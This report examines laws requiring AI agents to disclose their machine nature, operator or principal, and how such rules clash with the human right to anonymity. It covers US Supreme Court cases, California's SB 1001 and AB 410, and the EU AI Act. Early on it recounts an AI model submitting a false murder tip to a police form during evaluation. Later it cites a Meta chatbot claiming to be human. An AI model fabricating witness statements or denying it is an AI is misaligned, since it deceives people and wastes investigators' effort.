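# Mandatory identity disclosure for AI agents and the right of humans to stay anonymous

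## What must be disclosed, and what anonymity protects

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions online, such as posting, buying or writing to people, with little step-by-step direction. Some laws and proposals require only that an agent disclose to the people and businesses it deals with that it is a machine. Others also require the name of whoever runs it, or of the person it works for. These disclosure rules can conflict with older law that lets people speak and act anonymously, because website operators often cannot tell a machine from an anonymous person without learning something about the person.

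At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. Although it had seen nothing, the model wrote that it "may have information" and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

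The tip did little harm. It was marked as spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department searched the site's records and found the submission only after that, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

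The site takes anonymous tips, and the police advertised this from the start. "These tips can be 100% anonymous," Deputy Police Commissioner Dennis Wilson said at the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police launch website to help find suspects in unsolved murders* (2019). Richard Brown, whose son had died in a shooting that June, told reporters this mattered to him because people who do not want to tell anyone what they know can still enter it on the website. The City of Philadelphia's *Submit a tip to the police* page, which covers tips about any crime, asks for contact details only from people who want a follow-up. According to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), Claude gave no name or contact details, although its message ended by asking the police to get in touch.

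The form looked much like one from a nervous witness. A tip channel like this depends on people being able to use it without giving their names, and it works better if machines cannot pass as those people. If the site had required every sender to provide identification, it would have stopped Claude and probably many witnesses too. In July, the police did not know that a machine had sent the tip or that Anthropic was running the machine, and neither fact concerns a witness.

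### Nature, operator and principal

Disclosure rules differ in what they require an agent to reveal. Suppose Ana uses a software company's booking agent, which writes to a restaurant to reserve a table for dinner.

If the agent tells the restaurant only that it is an AI system, that is nature disclosure. The staff then know that they are not writing to a person, but they have learned nothing about Ana. They can keep their answers short or refuse to deal with software at all.

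Operator disclosure means telling the restaurant who runs the agent, in this case the software company. This matters most when something goes wrong. If the agent reserves forty tables on a Saturday and nobody turns up, the restaurant knows where to complain and whose software to block. In Philadelphia, operator disclosure would have let the police call Anthropic in July.

Principal disclosure means telling the restaurant whom the agent is acting for, in this case Ana. Restaurants usually want a name for a reservation, but almost any name will do, and Ana could give a friend's. A legal duty to give her true name would take away that option, which would matter more if she sent the same agent to book an appointment at a fertility clinic or with a divorce lawyer.

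If Ana runs free software on her own computer instead of buying a service, she is both the principal and the operator. A rule that requires operator disclosure would then require disclosure of her name, even if its drafters had only companies in mind. The effect of disclosure also depends on who receives the name. Anyone can find Ana's name in a public register, but if only the software company holds it, she is exposed to the company, anyone who breaks into its systems and any court that orders it to hand the name over.

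### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

Anonymity means acting without any name or lasting identifier that leads to the person. Pseudonymity means acting under a lasting name that is not publicly tied to a legal identity, such as a novelist's pen name or a forum member's username. The Philadelphia site has offered something close to both. Wilson explained in KYW Newsradio's *Philly police aim to close cases of unsolved murders* that a person who submits an anonymous tip receives a number and can use it to collect the standing $20,000 reward if the tip solves the case. The number serves as a limited pseudonym, since it lets the police connect the person who claims the money with the person who sent the tip.

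Unlinkability means that no one can tell that two acts came from the same person. If a witness sends tips about two murders and gets a different number for each, the tips are unlinkable, provided the site keeps no other trace, such as the computer's network address. Posting for years under one username links all the posts, and pseudonyms tend to fail because details in those posts, such as a job, a street or an illness, accumulate until they fit only one person.

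Agents make unlinkability more important. If Ana's agent carries a fixed serial number, the restaurant and the clinic can compare records and find that they share a customer, though neither has her name. A rule that requires only a label for the agent can therefore expose the person behind it if the label stays the same from one errand to the next.

### The right to speak without a name

In the United States, the right to stay anonymous rests on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech against government interference. The leading cases concern paper leaflets and door-to-door canvassing.

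In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that banned handbills unless they carried the names and addresses of their writers, printers and distributors. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets urging a boycott of merchants who dealt with companies that discriminated in hiring. The city defended the ordinance as a way to trace fraud, false advertising and libel. Justice Hugo Black answered that it was not limited to those, and that fear of reprisal could deter peaceful discussion of important matters. He added that anonymous pamphlets and books had played an important part in "the progress of mankind".

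The U.S. Supreme Court case *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) began with leaflets against a proposed school tax, which Margaret McIntyre distributed in Westerville, Ohio, in April 1988. Some were signed only "Concerned parents and tax payers", according to the summary of the opinion by Stevens (1995). Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. According to the FEC, the federal regulator of campaign finance, McIntyre kept distributing unsigned leaflets after she learned of the rule, and the state commission fined her $100. She died before the case ended, and her executor continued it.

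Ohio's highest court had upheld the fine. It considered the burden on speech reasonable because the law helped identify people who circulate false statements, according to RCFP (1995), a legal group for journalists. Supporters of disclosure by AI agents make a similar argument today. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, rejected the Ohio court's argument. He reasoned that Ohio already punished fraud and libel directly and could not do so indirectly by banning a whole category of unsigned writing, most of it honest. He also thought that the name of a private citizen would do little to help readers judge the leaflet if they didn't know the person. He called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

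In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, Thomas (1995) agreed with the result because he concluded that the founding generation understood the freedom of speech or of the press to include unsigned political leaflets. He did not weigh the value of anonymous speech. Scalia (1995) dissented, pointing out that every state except California had some law of this type. He saw these laws as a protection for elections that the Court should not strike down. His objection has some force for AI agents, since a legislature could say that software now floods elections with unsigned material at a scale that no pamphleteer of 1988 could manage. But that is an argument for disclosing which material comes from software, and voters can learn that without learning the name of a human pamphleteer like McIntyre.

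*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) comes closest to a modern verification scheme. An Ohio village required anyone who went door to door for a cause to register with the mayor's office, obtain a permit in their own name and show it on request. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule and won by eight votes to one. The Court rejected the village's argument that canvassers show their faces anyway, saying that a visible person can still have an interest in withholding their name. Householders already knew that a human was at the door. The permit also revealed the canvasser's name and gave the government a list of people with causes. The Court suggested, however, that a permit rule limited to commercial activity and the solicitation of money might have stood as a measure against fraud. An agent that buys and sells may therefore have a weaker claim to withhold its principal's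 identity than one that posts opinions.

A disclosure requirement can be unconstitutional even if the government is supposed to keep the names confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state attorney general, who was supposed to keep the names private. The state had collected the names of donors to tens of thousands of charities but had hardly used them to investigate fraud.

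### When a court may unmask a speaker

Anonymous speakers can still be held legally responsible for what they say. Someone who has been libeled can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask a judge to order the website or internet provider to hand over the name. But a company could sue only to learn which employee was speaking, then drop the case and fire that person. State courts have developed tests to prevent this.

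A New Jersey appeals court set the best-known test for when a plaintiff can learn an anonymous poster's name in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a case about Yahoo message board posts that criticised Dendrite, a software company. The plaintiff must first try to notify the poster, for example with a message on the same board, and give them time to respond. It must then identify the exact statements it complains of, show that they amount to a valid legal claim, and produce evidence for each element of that claim. If it does all this, the judge still weighs the strength of the case and the need for the poster's name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite failed because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

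In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court simplified the procedure. A town councilman wanted to identify a blogger who had attacked him under the name "Proud Citizen". The court kept the duty to notify the blogger and required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, the stage at which judges reject claims too weak for trial. The councilman did not have to prove the blogger's state of mind, which would be hard to prove without knowing who the blogger was. The court dropped the separate weighing of interests because it considered the summary judgment standard to include it already.

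Under both tests, a speaker is named only after someone has made a case against that particular speaker. A rule requiring every agent to announce its principal at the start of every conversation reverses that order, because every principal is named in advance, including the great majority against whom nobody has a complaint.

### Outside the United States

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so an American website may demand a passport from every user. International human rights law also applies mainly to states, but its leading text on anonymity covers online services more directly. In a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that encryption and anonymity give people a zone of privacy to form and express opinions. He accepted that states may restrict both, but only if the restriction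 has a clear basis in law, serves one of a short list of legitimate aims, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. In his view, blanket bans fail this test. He also urged states not to make identification a condition of access to online services or require SIM card registration. South Korea's Constitutional Court had by then struck down the country's real-name rule for large websites.

German law goes further and requires services themselves to let people use them anonymously or under a pseudonym, as far as this is technically possible and reasonable. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice applied this duty to Facebook, which had blocked the accounts of two people for not using their everyday names. The court held that Facebook could reasonably require users to give their real names at registration, but then had to let them appear to other users under a pseudonym. The court applied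 the law from before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, so the ruling is less certain authority for newer accounts. Still, it distinguishes what a platform may know from what everyone else may know, and the same distinction could apply to Ana, the software company and the restaurant.

### Where the protection stops

American courts have long allowed the state to require disclosure of who pays for politics. The Supreme Court upheld the disclosure of campaign contributions in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of nine justices upheld the duty to name the sponsor of a political advertisement. In *McIntyre*, Stevens distinguished campaign finance disclosure from Ohio's rule. He reasoned that voters can learn from a spending report whose interests a candidate may later serve, and that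 such a report reveals less about a person's thoughts than a signature on a leaflet does. By this logic, a legislature could probably require a campaign to disclose that it paid for ten thousand agents. The campaign cases offer much less support for requiring a single citizen to sign what her agent posts.

Age checks are the more recent limit, and they are more relevant to proving that a user is human. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld 6–3 a Texas law requiring websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government document or with data from transactions such as a mortgage. Justice Thomas, who had defended anonymous leaflets thirty years earlier, wrote the majority opinion. He accepted that the check burdens adults but called the burden incidental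 to the state's power to keep such material from children, and he applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its goal.

*Paxton* establishes that a state may sometimes require people to prove something about themselves before they read a website, even when the easiest proof is a document with their name on it. A legislature that wanted every social media user to prove they are human would cite the ruling. The analogy is imperfect because the ruling depended on a kind of speech that states may lawfully withhold from one group of people, and no state may withhold political argument from any group of humans.

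### The idea that machines should identify themselves

The duty proposed for machines has a shorter history. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, set it out in the article "Turing's Red Flag" (2016). The title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed judging machine intelligence by whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation, and to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag. Under Walsh's rule, designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. He meant the rule to cover physical machines as well as chat programs, because other drivers behave more safely if they know that a car is driving itself. Walsh asked for nature disclosure only. Under his rule, Claude would have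 opened its tip by stating that it was a machine, and the police would have known to disregard the memories of the street it described.

In "Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics" (2017), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed that a robot must always indicate the identity of its creator, controller or owner, so that somebody has to answer for the damage it does. These roles do not correspond exactly to operator and principal. The controller is usually the operator, the owner may be the operator or the principal, and the creator, the company that built the underlying model, may be neither. If naming any one of them is enough, Ana's booking agent can name the software company and not Ana. In his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Pasquale replaced "or" with "and", which, read literally, means that an individual who owns an agent must also be named. The book also contains a separate law against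 machines that counterfeit humanity, which is closer to Walsh's concern.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the comparison with counterfeiting in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. Governments punish people who make counterfeit money or knowingly pass it on, because it destroys trust in real money. Dennett argued that artificial people destroy trust between humans in the same way, and that the law should be similarly severe with both their makers and those who pass them on. He proposed a watermark, a hidden signal in the output that phones and computers could detect, much as photocopiers recognise a pattern printed on banknotes. A watermark is also a form of nature disclosure, but it doesn't need the agent's cooperation in each conversation, because the company that makes the system builds it in. It would have helped little in Philadelphia, because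 text watermarks depend on statistical patterns in word choice, and a three-sentence tip has too few words to show one reliably.

Walsh and Dennett asked for nothing that would identify a human being, and a company's name could satisfy Pasquale's first version. Whether the state may require people to include such a statement in their speech is a separate constitutional question about compelled speech. The threat to anonymity arises when lawmakers turn these ideas into rules that somebody has to enforce.

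### How a rule on machines reaches people

Mandatory disclosure for AI agents can reduce human anonymity by leading websites to require proof of humanity. A dishonest agent can leave off its label and look like any other visitor. A website that must catch such agents has to check all its visitors, and the surest way is to make people prove they are human, even though the duty to disclose applies to agents. At PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a witness would have to show a credential before telling the police what she saw. A scan of a driving licence would reveal her name, while some newer schemes aim to confirm only that she is a real person.

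Principal disclosure affects people more directly because it names them. A tenant who has an agent write to the housing authority about a landlord, or an employee who has one ask a regulator how to report a safety problem, loses the anonymity of an unsigned letter. Operator disclosure has the same effect on anyone who runs their own agent. People can also lose anonymity without being named, if their agent carries the same identifier from one website to the next.

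A loose legal definition of "bot" can also threaten people's anonymity. Laws on this subject often use the term to mean, roughly, an automated account or program, but their exact definitions differ. A loose one covers people who merely use tools, such as someone who schedules posts, a blind user whose software fills in forms, or a witness with little English who asks a chatbot to write up what she saw. The witness's tip would be true even though a chatbot wrote every word. If the law makes her label it as automated, the police may discard it as spam. If she omits the label, she breaks the law, and she would have to come forward to prove that the tip came from a witness.

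## California's bot disclosure law and the attempt to widen it

In 2018 California passed the first US law requiring some bots to disclose that they are bots, according to *Siri* (2018), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 1001 that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. The law requires only that disclosure, so an operator can comply without naming anyone. Early drafts covered far more accounts and gave large websites 72 hours to act on complaints about them. Civil liberties lawyers warned that people who had never run a bot would have to identify themselves to prove it. A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have widened the law.

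### What the 2018 law prohibits

The operative part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) is one long sentence, and a prosecutor would have to prove every element of it.

The account must be a bot, which the law defines as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person. This excludes someone who schedules a few posts in advance, and a witness who asks a chatbot to write up her tip but sends it herself. The drafting is flawed because the law defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that its bot's posts are the result of a person. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would leave the law with almost nothing to regulate.

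The person using the bot must also intend to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, and must do so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The two deceptions are separate, so if a mattress shop's bot calls itself Kevin but describes the mattresses accurately, the shop has misled its customers about the bot's identity but arguably not about the content of its messages.

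Finally, the law applies only when the deception is meant to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. It doesn't cover a bot that only poses as a lonely widower, or one that argues about a war when no election is near.

Anyone who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under California's bot disclosure law if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people who interact with the bot. Disclosure does not excuse a false claim about a product, because other advertising laws still apply.

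The ban applies to bots used "online", which the statute defines to include any public-facing website or app, whatever its size. A bot that deceives buyers on a hobby forum with 300 members is therefore as illegal as one that does so on Facebook, though neither site has to look for such bots. The statute separately defines an "online platform" as a public-facing website or app with at least ten million monthly visitors in the United States. It otherwise uses that term only in a clause stating that the law imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts. The law firm Perkins Coie also attaches the ten million figure to service providers. After the signing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group in San Francisco, wrote that the figure means the law targets large platforms and spares community-run forums, a reading the text does not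 support.

The misreading may come from an earlier draft. In mid-2018 the bill defined a bot as an account "on an online platform", according to *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a lawyer's defence of the bill from that year. The final definition omits those words.

### How the bill shrank

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in February 2018, when legislators were still absorbing the news about Russian-run accounts in the 2016 presidential election. The March version covered bots on any subject if the person using them intended to mislead, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). It defined a bot as a machine or program that a reasonable person could not recognise as artificial. Websites with 50 million or more monthly American visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots and to update the state attorney general regularly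 on those reports and their responses. They would have had 72 hours to investigate each report and decide whether to label or remove the account.

Opponents thought the definition of a bot was too broad, and Hertzberg agreed to a new one that was broader in at least one respect. It covered any online account that was "either automated or designed to mimic" the account of a natural person, so a parody account run by hand could have counted as a bot. The same amendments would have presumed an intent to mislead whenever a bot was unlabelled.

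The committee's analysis also describes a related Assembly bill, AB 1950, which came much closer to requiring operator disclosure. It would have required social media sites to determine which accounts were automated, label them, and link each one to a natural person. Platforms would then have held a name for every automated account, including poetry bots and joke accounts.

By June, Hertzberg was telling reporters that he had narrowed his bill, according to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018). The final version limited the ban to sales and elections, again required proof of intent, and dropped the reporting system. The Assembly passed it 64 to 14 on August 30, and the Senate agreed 32 to 7 the next day, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy.

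### The human accused of being a bot

EFF's first objection concerned the 72-hour rule. In a letter of April 12, EFF (2018) compared it with the takedown system in American copyright law, under which websites tend to remove whatever someone complains about because investigating costs more and carries legal risk. EFF warned that people who wanted to silence an opponent would learn to report them as a bot. Supporters of the bill answered that a site could label the account and leave it up. EFF replied that a label that leads readers to discount a speaker can do as much harm as a ban.

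In a second letter, dated May 21, EFF addressed how a site would decide whether an account was a bot. The site could check the account's network address, mouse movements or typing rhythm, but EFF pointed out that these signals are unreliable for some groups. People who hide their network address with a VPN or the Tor browser can look automated, and so can disabled users who dictate their posts. Many of the people who take the most care to stay anonymous use a VPN or Tor, so this kind of detection would flag them as bots more often than other users.

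A person the site wrongly labelled as a bot would then have to prove she was human, and EFF expected platforms to ask for identity verification at that point. A rule that only required automated accounts to carry the word "bot" would therefore have led to people having to show a passport because someone disliked their posts.

In the law review article *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) showed that the problem remains even when platforms have no duties under the law. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician running for re-election. The politician suspects a bot and complains to the prosecutor, who has only a username. To find out whether anyone broke the law, she has to identify whoever is behind the account. If it is a bot, the operator faces charges, but if the poster is a retired schoolteacher, he has to come forward and show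 that he typed the posts himself. Lamo and Calo concluded that "virtually every instance of enforcement will involve unmasking".

The tests that protect anonymous speakers from private plaintiffs may not help the schoolteacher much, because criminal investigators can face a less demanding standard. Lamo and Calo cite a 2017 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the western states let a grand jury identify people who had anonymously reviewed their employer on Glassdoor.

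A platform or a trusted third party could certify that the account belongs to a human without disclosing the person's name. But the prosecutor would be free to disregard the certificate, so Lamo and Calo wanted legislators to write such a procedure into the law, perhaps with penalties for false accusations. SB 1001 includes neither the procedure nor the penalties. In 2019 Lamo and Calo also thought that an accused person could usually clear himself by holding a conversation, since chatbots were still poor at it. This defense no longer works. By 2025 legislative staff in Sacramento were citing an experiment in which most of the 1,000 participants could not tell a bot's social media posts from a human's.

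The objection concerns people who are not bots and so have no label to add. The usual reply, that a bare label reveals no name, does not address their situation. The reply is correct for honest bot operators, who can put "automated account" in the profile and stay as anonymous as before. EFF accepted that labelling an account does not by itself remove anonymity.

The narrowing of SB 1001 protects anonymous speakers more than the reply does. A prosecutor now needs some reason to suspect that someone knowingly deceived people in connection with a sale or a vote, which rules out most quarrels between strangers online. In commercial cases, the suspect will often be a business with a public name. The remaining danger is in elections, where Lamo and Calo set their example and where the claim to anonymity has been strongest since *McIntyre*.

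### A label as compelled speech

The other constitutional objection, which would hold even if nobody lost their anonymity, is that a disclosure law makes people say something they would rather leave out. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech almost as strictly as its power to silence people.

Advertising is the main exception. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising in newspapers that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Requiring a shop's sales bot to disclose that it is automated seems to meet that standard easily.

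A court can reject a required disclosure even if it is true, as the Supreme Court did in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), two months before SB 1001 passed. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. It had also required unlicensed centres to state that they had no medical licence. The Court ruled against the first notice because it advertised someone else's services on a controversial subject. The second notice was closer to a bot label because it stated a plain fact about the speaker. The Court ruled against it too, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and had demanded the statement in large type and in many languages, even on a billboard with only two other words.

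A legislature that wants bots to identify themselves therefore has to show what harm the label prevents, and Lamo and Calo doubt that any single harm could justify a label on every bot. They describe a study by the political scientist Kevin Munger, who built Twitter accounts that posed as black or white men and rebuked users for using a racist slur. Rebukes from apparent white men with many followers reduced use of the slur the most. The experiment could not have worked if the accounts had been labeled "I am a bot." Some artists also depend on readers not knowing whether a person or a program is writing.

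Lamo and Calo also argue that a label does too little. Ten thousand automated followers make a candidate look popular even if every profile is labeled as automated, because few people open the profiles. This is a fair criticism of SB 1001's election provision, which relies on voters reading a disclosure. They add that once every bot carries a label, platforms and foreign governments can filter out all automated speech.

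Two 2025 rulings on related laws fit this division between commerce and everything else. In *National Retail Federation v. James*, a federal judge in New York applied *Zauderer* and dismissed a challenge to a state law that makes shops tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in Sacramento struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material. The law exempted satire only if it was labelled, and the judge had earlier ruled that a label of the required size would fill the screen of the plaintiff's parody video. Neither case concerned SB 1001, which nobody appears to have challenged in court.

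No one appears to have enforced SB 1001. It contains no penalty, so a case would probably go through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice and carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Public prosecutors can use that law, and so can a person who has lost money. An article by ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, argues that private citizens cannot sue under SB 1001 directly. The half of SB 1001 that covers elections may be hard to enforce this way, because a volunteer who runs a deceptive campaign bot may not be engaged in a business practice.

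### What AB 410 would have changed

Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required anyone who uses a bot "to autonomously communicate with another" to ensure that the bot discloses that it is a bot when it first communicates with a person, answers truthfully if the person asks, and does not try to mislead them about it. These duties would have applied regardless of subject or intent. The old ban on deception for a sale or a vote would have stayed in place. Public prosecutors could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation.

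The duty to answer truthfully addresses cases where a chatbot contradicts its label. *WIRED* reporters had tested a Meta chatbot that played a private chef called Max. The app displayed a notice that the messages were generated by AI, but when the reporters asked the chatbot whether it was an AI, it answered that it was "the real deal, baby". Under SB 1001, a clear enough notice would be sufficient even if the chatbot then denied being an AI.

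The bill also replaced the definition of a bot. The new definition covered applications as well as accounts, but only if a reasonable person could believe the bot was human and substantially all of its posts or actions were the output of generative AI. This would have widened the law for chatbots, which is how the change is usually described, but it would also have excluded some bots that SB 1001 covers. For example, a program that posts the same five pre-written messages about a candidate all day is a bot under SB 1001. Because it doesn't use generative AI, neither the new duties nor the old ban would have applied to it under AB 410.

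The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) defends the bill against EFF, which had again written that requiring all bots to disclose themselves would violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff considered this debatable. In 2018 most bots delivered messages that a programmer had written, so their posts were that programmer's speech, but nobody chooses the words of generative AI in advance. The staff drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the link between a person's choices and a machine's output. They conceded that somebody who carefully shapes a model to express their own views might still have a claim to protection.

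This argument helps the state defend the label, but it doesn't help a human who is mistaken for a bot, because her speech already has full protection and proving that it is hers remains difficult. Oakland Privacy, a local group and the only opponent on the committee's list, came closest to raising this problem. It argued that people use aliases online to avoid harassment or losing a job, and that whistleblowers might one day use bots to get information out. It proposed keeping the law aimed at deceptive bots. The group withdrew its opposition at the April 1 hearing, where the committee took up amendments that limited the bill to autonomous bots and made the people who use them liable.

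AB 410 then passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 13 to 0, with Microsoft among its supporters. On August 29, 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost, held it back. Its staff had warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts. The industry group CCIA noted that the bill could move again in 2026, but the two-year session ended on November 30, 2026, and that month the record in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) still showed the August 2025 hold as the last action. A related 2026 bill, SB 1159, would establish that words such as "person" and "member of the public" in certain transparency and governance laws do not include AI systems, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

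### Four accounts under both texts

Suppose an AI system called Maya answers questions about luggage in a chat window on an airline's website. Maya is a bot under SB 1001, but the airline breaks that law only if it hides this to deceive customers about the content of Maya's messages in order to sell them something. Truthfully telling a traveller that a suitcase may weigh 23 kilos does not break the law. AB 410 would have required the airline to disclose at the first message that Maya is a bot, because a reasonable person could mistake Maya for an employee. Nobody's anonymity is at stake, since the customer already knows the airline's name.

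A man who asks a chatbot to draft his posts about zoning, then pastes them into his own account, is not running a bot under SB 1001, because he decides what to post and when, and nothing about the account is automated. AB 410 comes closer to covering him, because generative AI writes substantially all of his posts. He would have fallen outside it only because his account is not automated and does not communicate autonomously. Readers can't see either fact from the fluent, regular, machine-written text posted under a made-up name. If a neighbour reported him, he would have to show that he posts the text himself.

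The third account belongs to an anonymous satirist who has set up an AI system to post, without supervision, as a pompous fictional adviser to the mayor. SB 1001 does not apply to the account for most of the year. During the mayor's re-election campaign, a prosecutor could argue that the account is meant to influence votes, but would still have to prove an intent to deceive readers about the content, and satirists usually expect readers to recognize the satire. AB 410 would have required a label if a reasonable person could believe the adviser was human. The label would weaken the joke but would not name the satirist. If she left it off, she would risk a penalty of $1,000 per violation, with no rule on whether violations are counted by post or by reader. The prosecutor would need her name to collect the penalty.

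The hardest case is an agent that writes posts for a small charity and waits for a volunteer to approve each one. Whether SB 1001 applies depends on whether an approved post is "the result of a person". It probably is if the volunteer reads the posts and rejects some of them. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that limiting AB 410 to autonomous communication would exempt bots with some form of human oversight. They compared this with a 2024 California law on AI-written messages to patients, which requires no disclaimer when a licensed health worker has reviewed the message. But AB 410 never defined "autonomously". A volunteer who clicks "approve" on 400 posts in an hour has overseen them in some sense, and an operator who wanted to avoid the label could hire someone to do that.

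To tell the charity's agent from an unsupervised one, an investigator would have to see the approval records, which show who the volunteer is and when she was working. A human-review exemption spares people from labelling their own speech, but to claim it they have to prove facts about a particular person's work.

### When later state laws require disclosure

Other states, and California itself, have since passed narrower rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), for example, covers companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing social relationship with a user. These laws place the duty mainly on businesses and professionals who deal with consumers. An official who suspects a violation can check by opening the company's chat window, without asking any user or anonymous poster who they are. None of the laws in the table requires disclosure of the name of a chatbot's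 user.

| Law | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers; people in licensed occupations | When a consumer clearly asks; in licensed occupations, at the start of high-risk interactions |
| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Before first use, on return after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks |
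| Maine, LD 1727 (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots in trade | Whenever a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Whenever a reasonable user would take the chatbot for a human; for users known to be minors, in every case, with reminders at least every three hours |

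## The EU AI Act's duty on agents to say what they are and for whom they act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required anyone who supplies a chatbot or AI agent in the European Union to design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. This duty is broader than California's because it applies whatever the conversation is about and whether or not anyone means to deceive. The article requires an agent to disclose only that it is a machine, but on July 20 the European Commission stated in guidelines that an agent must also disclose the person for whom it acts. On that reading, Ana's booking agent has to tell the restaurant that it is acting for her.

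### Who owes the notice, and when

Article 50(1) binds the provider of an AI system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into use under their own name. This includes providers that charge nothing, and those outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system in a professional capacity, have other duties, such as labelling deepfakes, but this one falls on providers alone, according to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. In Ana's case the provider is the software company.

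The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set four conditions for the duty to apply:

- The system must be an AI system, which an ordinary out-of-office reply is not.
- The provider must intend it to interact with people, who can give it input and get a response that fits. A spam filter does not do this.
- The interaction must be direct. A customer service worker who uses an AI tool to help her write to a customer stands between the two, so the customer gets no notice.
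- The other side must be a natural person. A clinic's receptionist counts even though she acts for the clinic, but the clinic's scheduling software does not. If Ana's agent reserves her table by exchanging data with the restaurant's computer and no human reads the exchange, neither side has to disclose anything under Article 50(1).

The notice must reach each person by the start of their first exchange with the system. Providers can choose its form, such as a chatbot's greeting, a spoken sentence on the phone or a label at the top of an email. The Commission rejects several common shortcuts, including a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark and the bare word "assistant". One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are easily misled or may grow attached, as with health advice and AI companions. A system must also disclose that it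 is an AI when someone asks. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published that May, had only encouraged this. California's AB 410 would have imposed the same duty.

A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a chatbot on a shop's help page. The provider of an agent that writes to strangers can hardly ever use the exception, because the general public includes children and people who know little about AI.

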